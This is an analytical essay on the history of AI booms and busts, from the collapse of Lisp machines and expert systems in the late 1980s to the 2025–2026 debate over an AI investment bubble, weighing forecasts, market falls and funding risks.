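The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in 1987. Any computer could run Lisp, but large Lisp programs were painfully slow on a mainframe that many people shared. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had therefore designed a personal computer for the language, and in 1980 they founded two rival firms, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., to sell it.

The Lisp machine business depended on ordinary computers running Lisp poorly. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems were becoming as powerful as Lisp machines and cost less, and other firms sold versions of Lisp to run on them. By Crevier's account, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. Customers had reason to switch to the cheaper machines even if they were still enthusiastic about AI.

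Expert systems had a different problem. Companies bought them to save on experts, but soon found that they needed new experts to maintain them. The number of rules keeps growing because rules have exceptions. McCarthy, who wanted a better logic for common sense, worried about rules such as "all birds can fly", which is false for birds that are newborn, injured or shut in a box. Someone also has to update the rules when a business changes its products or procedures.

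By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. In 1984 Feigenbaum said that a knowledge engineer who led a group could earn as much as $100,000 a year. Even if Digital had paid all 59 people that much, their salaries would have come to about $6 million, far below the savings it claimed, so employing them may still have been a bargain. Digital sold complicated computers in large numbers, so each improvement to the rules saved it money many times. But according to Haigh, few companies could keep up that sort of investment, particularly as a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

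The mathematician Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. McCorduck writes that Schwartz dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". He thought the agency should fund whatever technology was about to take off, and he didn't believe that AI was next. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year and later made high-performance numerical computing its main goal.

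Of the episodes in this story, the collapse of the late 1980s comes closest to supporting the hype thesis. DARPA had sold a programme on ambitious promises, much of the work had disappointed, and Schwartz, who thought little of the results, cut the money. But according to Haigh, budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, and speech recognition, one of the programme's main lines of research, had gone well. A more sympathetic director could have pointed to that success and saved more of the programme. Schwartz's decision also looks worse in hindsight. Russell and Norvig report that, by DARPA's own account, a planning program from the same initiative, which helped organise American military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

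The planners of the Fifth Generation project had hoped to build machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures, but the project ended in 1992 without them. The Lisp machine market had collapsed and Schwartz had made his cuts five years earlier, so this outcome could not have caused either, though it may have prolonged the slump.

Garvey complains that American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure, with many claiming they had never taken the threat seriously, but did not judge their own programmes by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference said the initiative was already a success because "We've got the money."

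### Hype or a bad product?

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became a business at about the same time. Both started with bold ideas that many people thought impractical. University and industrial laboratories then built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold the results. Pioneers of both won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. But relational databases became standard in large organisations and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies, while the market for expert systems collapsed.

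The comparison with databases is a good argument against the idea that bold claims cause a technology to fail. Customers forgave the database companies' claims because the product worked and an ordinary company could learn to run it. Most companies never built up the skills they needed for expert systems.

But Haigh does not show that the two technologies were equally overhyped. Expert systems came with talk of better brains and national decline, and databases probably weren't sold that way, so the comparison can't show that hype was harmless. It suggests that a bad fit between the product and its buyers was enough to make the market collapse, and hype made that fit worse. A company that believed its rules would replace scarce experts had no reason to budget for permanent staff to maintain those rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made a similar point in 1986, writing that it was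 unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product that "did not perform as promised".

Hype also made the boom bigger, so there was more to lose when it ended. Without hype, some of the companies Schank worried about would never have set up an AI group and would have had none to close, though Digital would probably have built XCON anyway.

### What survived

Interest in AI fell a long way. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no one won a Turing Award for work in AI between 1995 and 2010. But Haigh's claim that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it is a little too strong. Japan carried on until 1992, and DARPA-funded work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later ones.

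Universities kept teaching AI. In 1988 a task force on the computer science curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and in 1991 the ACM and another professional society recommended that every student take nine hours of lectures on it. Haigh himself studied AI at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, in a department with four AI lecturers and a group of funded doctoral students.

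Some of the most important research carried on under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. McDermott had expected researchers to change names to escape a backlash, and some companies were already doing so before any backlash came. At the 1984 panel, a member of a large company's AI group said its staff were trying to drop the term "AI" and were replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". Haigh gives another reason why research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting connections between simple units, went by other names. The leading AI textbooks covered only symbolic methods, so neural network researchers had little claim to the name "AI" in the first place.

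The slump may not have been worldwide either. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

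## Does the history warn of a new AI winter?

The two earlier slumps give little reason to expect AI research to stall again. There is a stronger case that many investors will lose money, but it rests mostly on AI companies' current finances and on past booms in railways and the internet.

### Earlier warnings

People have warned of another winter several times since the last one. In 2008, the computer scientist James Hendler wrote about how to avoid one, and other commentators predicted one around 2018. A boom came instead. Thomas Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that during the 2010s machine learning produced tools that "exceeded expectations in one application after another". Investors became even more enthusiastic after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

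In August 2023 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, asked whether generative AI, which produces text, pictures and computer code, would be a financial "dud". He argued that all the companies were using similar methods and data, so none could keep a lead, and price wars would eat up the profits. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) he says events have proved him right. Prices have fallen and competition has grown, as he predicted, but sales have also grown enormously. His argument was about the economics of the product and did not depend on the history of AI winters.

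A more typical warning is the Genetic Literacy Project's *A timeline of artificial intelligence (AI), 1940s to today* (May 2024). It begins with a 1958 newspaper story about the Perceptron, an early pattern-recognition machine. The US Navy expected it to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. The article finds similar claims today and places the current boom in a "boom-and-bust cycle" as old as the field. In the two years after it appeared, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected.

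A warning of an AI winter that gives no date could always come true later. But a funder who stopped funding AI in 2018 would have missed most of what came next.

### The bubble debate of 2025 and 2026

Haigh's column, published in February 2025, is one of the more careful recent warnings. He denies there was a winter in the 1970s, so he can't cite two busts as evidence, and he stresses how much has changed. AI used to be mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely used outside the laboratory, whereas it is now mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely used. Hype is one of the few things he finds in both periods.

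He writes that "investors will surely be disappointed" even if the technology lives up to the hype. His evidence comes from other industries. Railways transformed the United States, but overexcited European investors funded far too many, and J. P. Morgan later bought up struggling lines cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which made internet equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company. Its sales and profits are higher now, but it is no longer among the 50 most valuable.

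Other writers draw more on AI's own past. Ted Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, applies the rise and fall of expert systems to today's language models. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that marketing has "vastly overrated" what the technology can do.

Public warnings of an AI bubble multiplied as AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. In November Mark Minevich wrote in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026) that "the AI gold rush as we knew it is over". Marcus thought the bubble had finally popped. Huxiu's *We Studied 914 AI Companies and Rethought Bubbles* (2026, in Chinese) counted 58 such warnings from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade.

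Economists at Cambridge and London Business School have tried to work out when such warnings deserve attention. They used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation, as Joe Wilkins reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (2026). They found that journalists "cry wolf" all the time, but that a bubble is much more likely when they do so more than usual. The method gave a 97% probability of a bubble for September 2026, compared with 94% for the period before the internet crash of 2000.

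That result is serious, but it concerns financial markets, not whether the technology works. It also comes from journalism, and journalists who know the story of the AI winters may warn about AI more often than they would about another industry in the same condition.

### What two cases can prove

The argument from history is that AI boomed twice on big promises and went bust both times, so now that people are making big promises again, another bust is coming.

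Two cases would be weak evidence even if both were clear, and the 1970s case is doubtful. The argument also leaves out booms that did not end in a bust. Businesses made bold claims for relational databases, which succeeded, and the machine learning boom of the 2010s was followed by an even larger one. If people hype AI in both good and bad decades, hype doesn't predict when a bad one will come.

Huxiu's analysis, by a group called Dongcha Beating, uses a bigger sample. The group followed 15 waves of enthusiasm within AI, from expert systems to self-driving cars and language models, and collected 239 public promises with a target year. Companies kept only about 10% of them on time. Funding for office automation fell by 86% in two years, and funding for computer vision by 67%. But private investment in AI as a whole never halved for long, because investors moved to the next idea.

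This counts against the hype thesis, since broken promises have been common but general collapses have been rare. But the figures cover only private investment, so they can't show why DARPA cut its budget, and the group chose companies that had been important in each wave.

The history is more useful for checking whether the problems that did the damage before are present now. The main weakness of expert systems was that ordinary companies could not maintain them. Today, customers can use a chatbot without special staff. Haigh points out that programmers with only a vague idea of how machine learning works can add it to a product. Many companies still struggle to show that AI saves them money, but this is a milder problem than having to hire a team of knowledge engineers.

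The makers of Lisp machines failed because customers could get the same thing for less elsewhere. Their failure has a closer parallel today. In a conversation reported by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), Marcus said that the price of using language models had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. He also thought that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks. This competition is very good for customers, but it could bankrupt some of the companies.

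The current boom depends heavily on a few companies, much as early AI depended on a few officials at ARPA. The chipmaker Nvidia has financed many of its own customers. Marcus's *Game over, man?* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, was expected to rein in such deals. One executive with different priorities could therefore matter a great deal, as Jack Schwartz did at DARPA in 1987.

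Laws can still stop funding for reasons unrelated to anyone's promises. In November 2026, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, banks paused billions of dollars in loans for data centres in South-East Asia. New American rules required separate licences for centres that served Chinese cloud companies, and the banks did not want to lend until they knew who would get one.

So several of the old dangers are present, but they are mostly the ones that the hype thesis leaves out.

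### Are today's claims inflated?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts and concluded that most people had underestimated AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026). The general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred.

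| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

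Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most other forecasters, but still guessed far too low.

The progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a reward of $1 million each, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

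These results make part of Haigh's case out of date. In 2024 he gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a well-known game-show puzzle in which a player chooses between doors hiding a car or a goat. ChatGPT gave the standard advice each time, although his changes had made that advice wrong. He took this as evidence that language models only seem to reason, because they have seen the classic problems in training. That was a fair test of the model he used, but a model can't have copied the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. His warning to investors does not depend on the puzzle.

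Todd has an interest in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he used forecasts recorded beforehand, and he reports his own misses. The larger problem is that his title claims more than his evidence shows. The hype thesis is about the people who promote AI, and they may have promised too much even if superforecasters expected too little.

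Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He writes that someone would have done "pretty well" by assuming that what the leaders predicted for the next six months would take between six and 18 months. A year's delay could bankrupt a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, even if it hardly matters to a scientist.

OpenAI has already disappointed on this smaller scale. By the end of November 2026, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This was a very large sum for such a young company, but it had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may also prove too high.

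A less flattering record comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

- that AI would make radiologists obsolete;
- that it would write 90% of code by 2025;
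- that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions are far too few to calculate a success rate, especially when the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. But they suggest a pattern that fits Todd's results. AI has done better than expected on tests with clear answers, while predictions about when it would take over people's work have tended to be too early. Self-driving cars also fit this pattern. Companies have kept six of the 95 promises about them in Huxiu's collection of 239.

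Herbert Simon's errors give some reason to doubt today's forecasts. Haigh compares current leaders with Simon, who was also a brilliant insider with impressive programs, and who assumed that the remaining problems would be no harder than the ones he had solved. But Haigh makes Simon sound rasher than he was by giving his 1960 forecast a deadline of ten years instead of twenty.

But Simon's mistakes are old evidence about different methods, and we now have a more recent record to use. It justifies being somewhat skeptical of the dates company leaders give, and more skeptical when they talk about jobs or the physical world. It gives no reason to expect test results to fall short of forecasts, since most people have recently underestimated progress on tests.

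The deadlines for the boldest promises have not yet passed. According to Haigh, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expected in 2024 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would arrive within four or five years, so nobody can judge that forecast wrong before 2028 or 2029.

### Three things a new winter could mean

In *AI winter and AI bubble* (2025), Brigitte Nerlich notes that people were already asking whether the supposed bubble was in AI technology or in AI markets. The word "winter" blurs this distinction because it can mean that share prices and investment fall, that research funding falls, or that technical progress stalls.

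Share prices have already fallen a long way. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%, according to Nathan Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Nvidia fell nearly 8% more on 4 December. Oracle, which builds data centres for AI, reached its lowest price in more than three years that day, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

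Doubts about whether AI spending can last were part of the reason. But Bomey also mentions tighter credit, a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, an investigation into the company's accounts, and voters' support for bans on new data centres. A future historian could easily leave these out and write that hype led to disappointment, which led to a crash.

Investment has held up better than prices. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale in history, although the shares soon fell below the offer price. Nvidia reported rapidly growing demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was still raising a $20 billion fund while banks paused loans in Asia.

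Even so, the spending is hard to justify by current sales. Huxiu's analysis puts capital spending by the four biggest technology companies at 2.44% of American economic output, or more than $700 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November and Anthropic's, by Todd's figure, about $65 billion in September. The comparison is a little unfair, because the four companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and other customers. But AI sales will have to grow several times over to pay for this spending.

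Some of the sales also depend on the investment, because chipmakers and cloud companies put money into AI companies that spend it on the investors' chips or computing services. In October the International Monetary Fund counted 14 such circular deals, according to another Ifeng article. The deals used nearly $1 trillion in shares and debt to support about $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If one large customer can't pay, its suppliers could lose money, and then so could their lenders.

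The investor Jim Chanos, who makes money when shares fall, said on the same podcast as Marcus that returns on new data-centre spending peaked in 2024. If the decline continues, he expects even the best-placed companies to earn less than their cost of capital by the middle of 2027. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon make large profits from older businesses, so they could survive a bad investment that would have ruined an internet start-up in 2000.

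Senator argues that busts hurt research as well as commercial investment. The 1980s boom depended on what Haigh calls "a flood of public money", much of which DARPA could cut off. Today private companies pay for the most expensive research, and Haigh says that most of the leading ones fund only work directly connected to possible products. Their researchers may be less vulnerable to government cuts but more vulnerable to a fall in the stock market. There is little sign so far that companies have cut research because of the autumn's losses.

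The test results and the solved problems in mathematics are strong evidence that technical progress had not stalled by the autumn of 2026. In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman calls AI remarkable but doubts that the companies building it will capture enough of the benefit to recover their costs. According to a Chinese summary of his October article in *Foreign Affairs*, the investor and writer Ruchir Sharma expects a crash to wipe out many of about 70,000 AI start-ups while a few survivors carry the technology forward.

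The internet followed this course after 2000, and AI followed a similar one after the 1980s. In a column on that period, Haigh describes how a loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. Some of those led to today's systems, so the last winter may even have helped the field.

A new AI winter might do more harm than the earlier ones. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing a single family of models, and few universities or start-ups could continue that kind of work if the large companies stopped. The existing data centres would remain, and a buyer could get them cheaply, as Morgan did with the railways. But researchers who need ten times more computing power for the next model would have to wait until somebody would pay for it.
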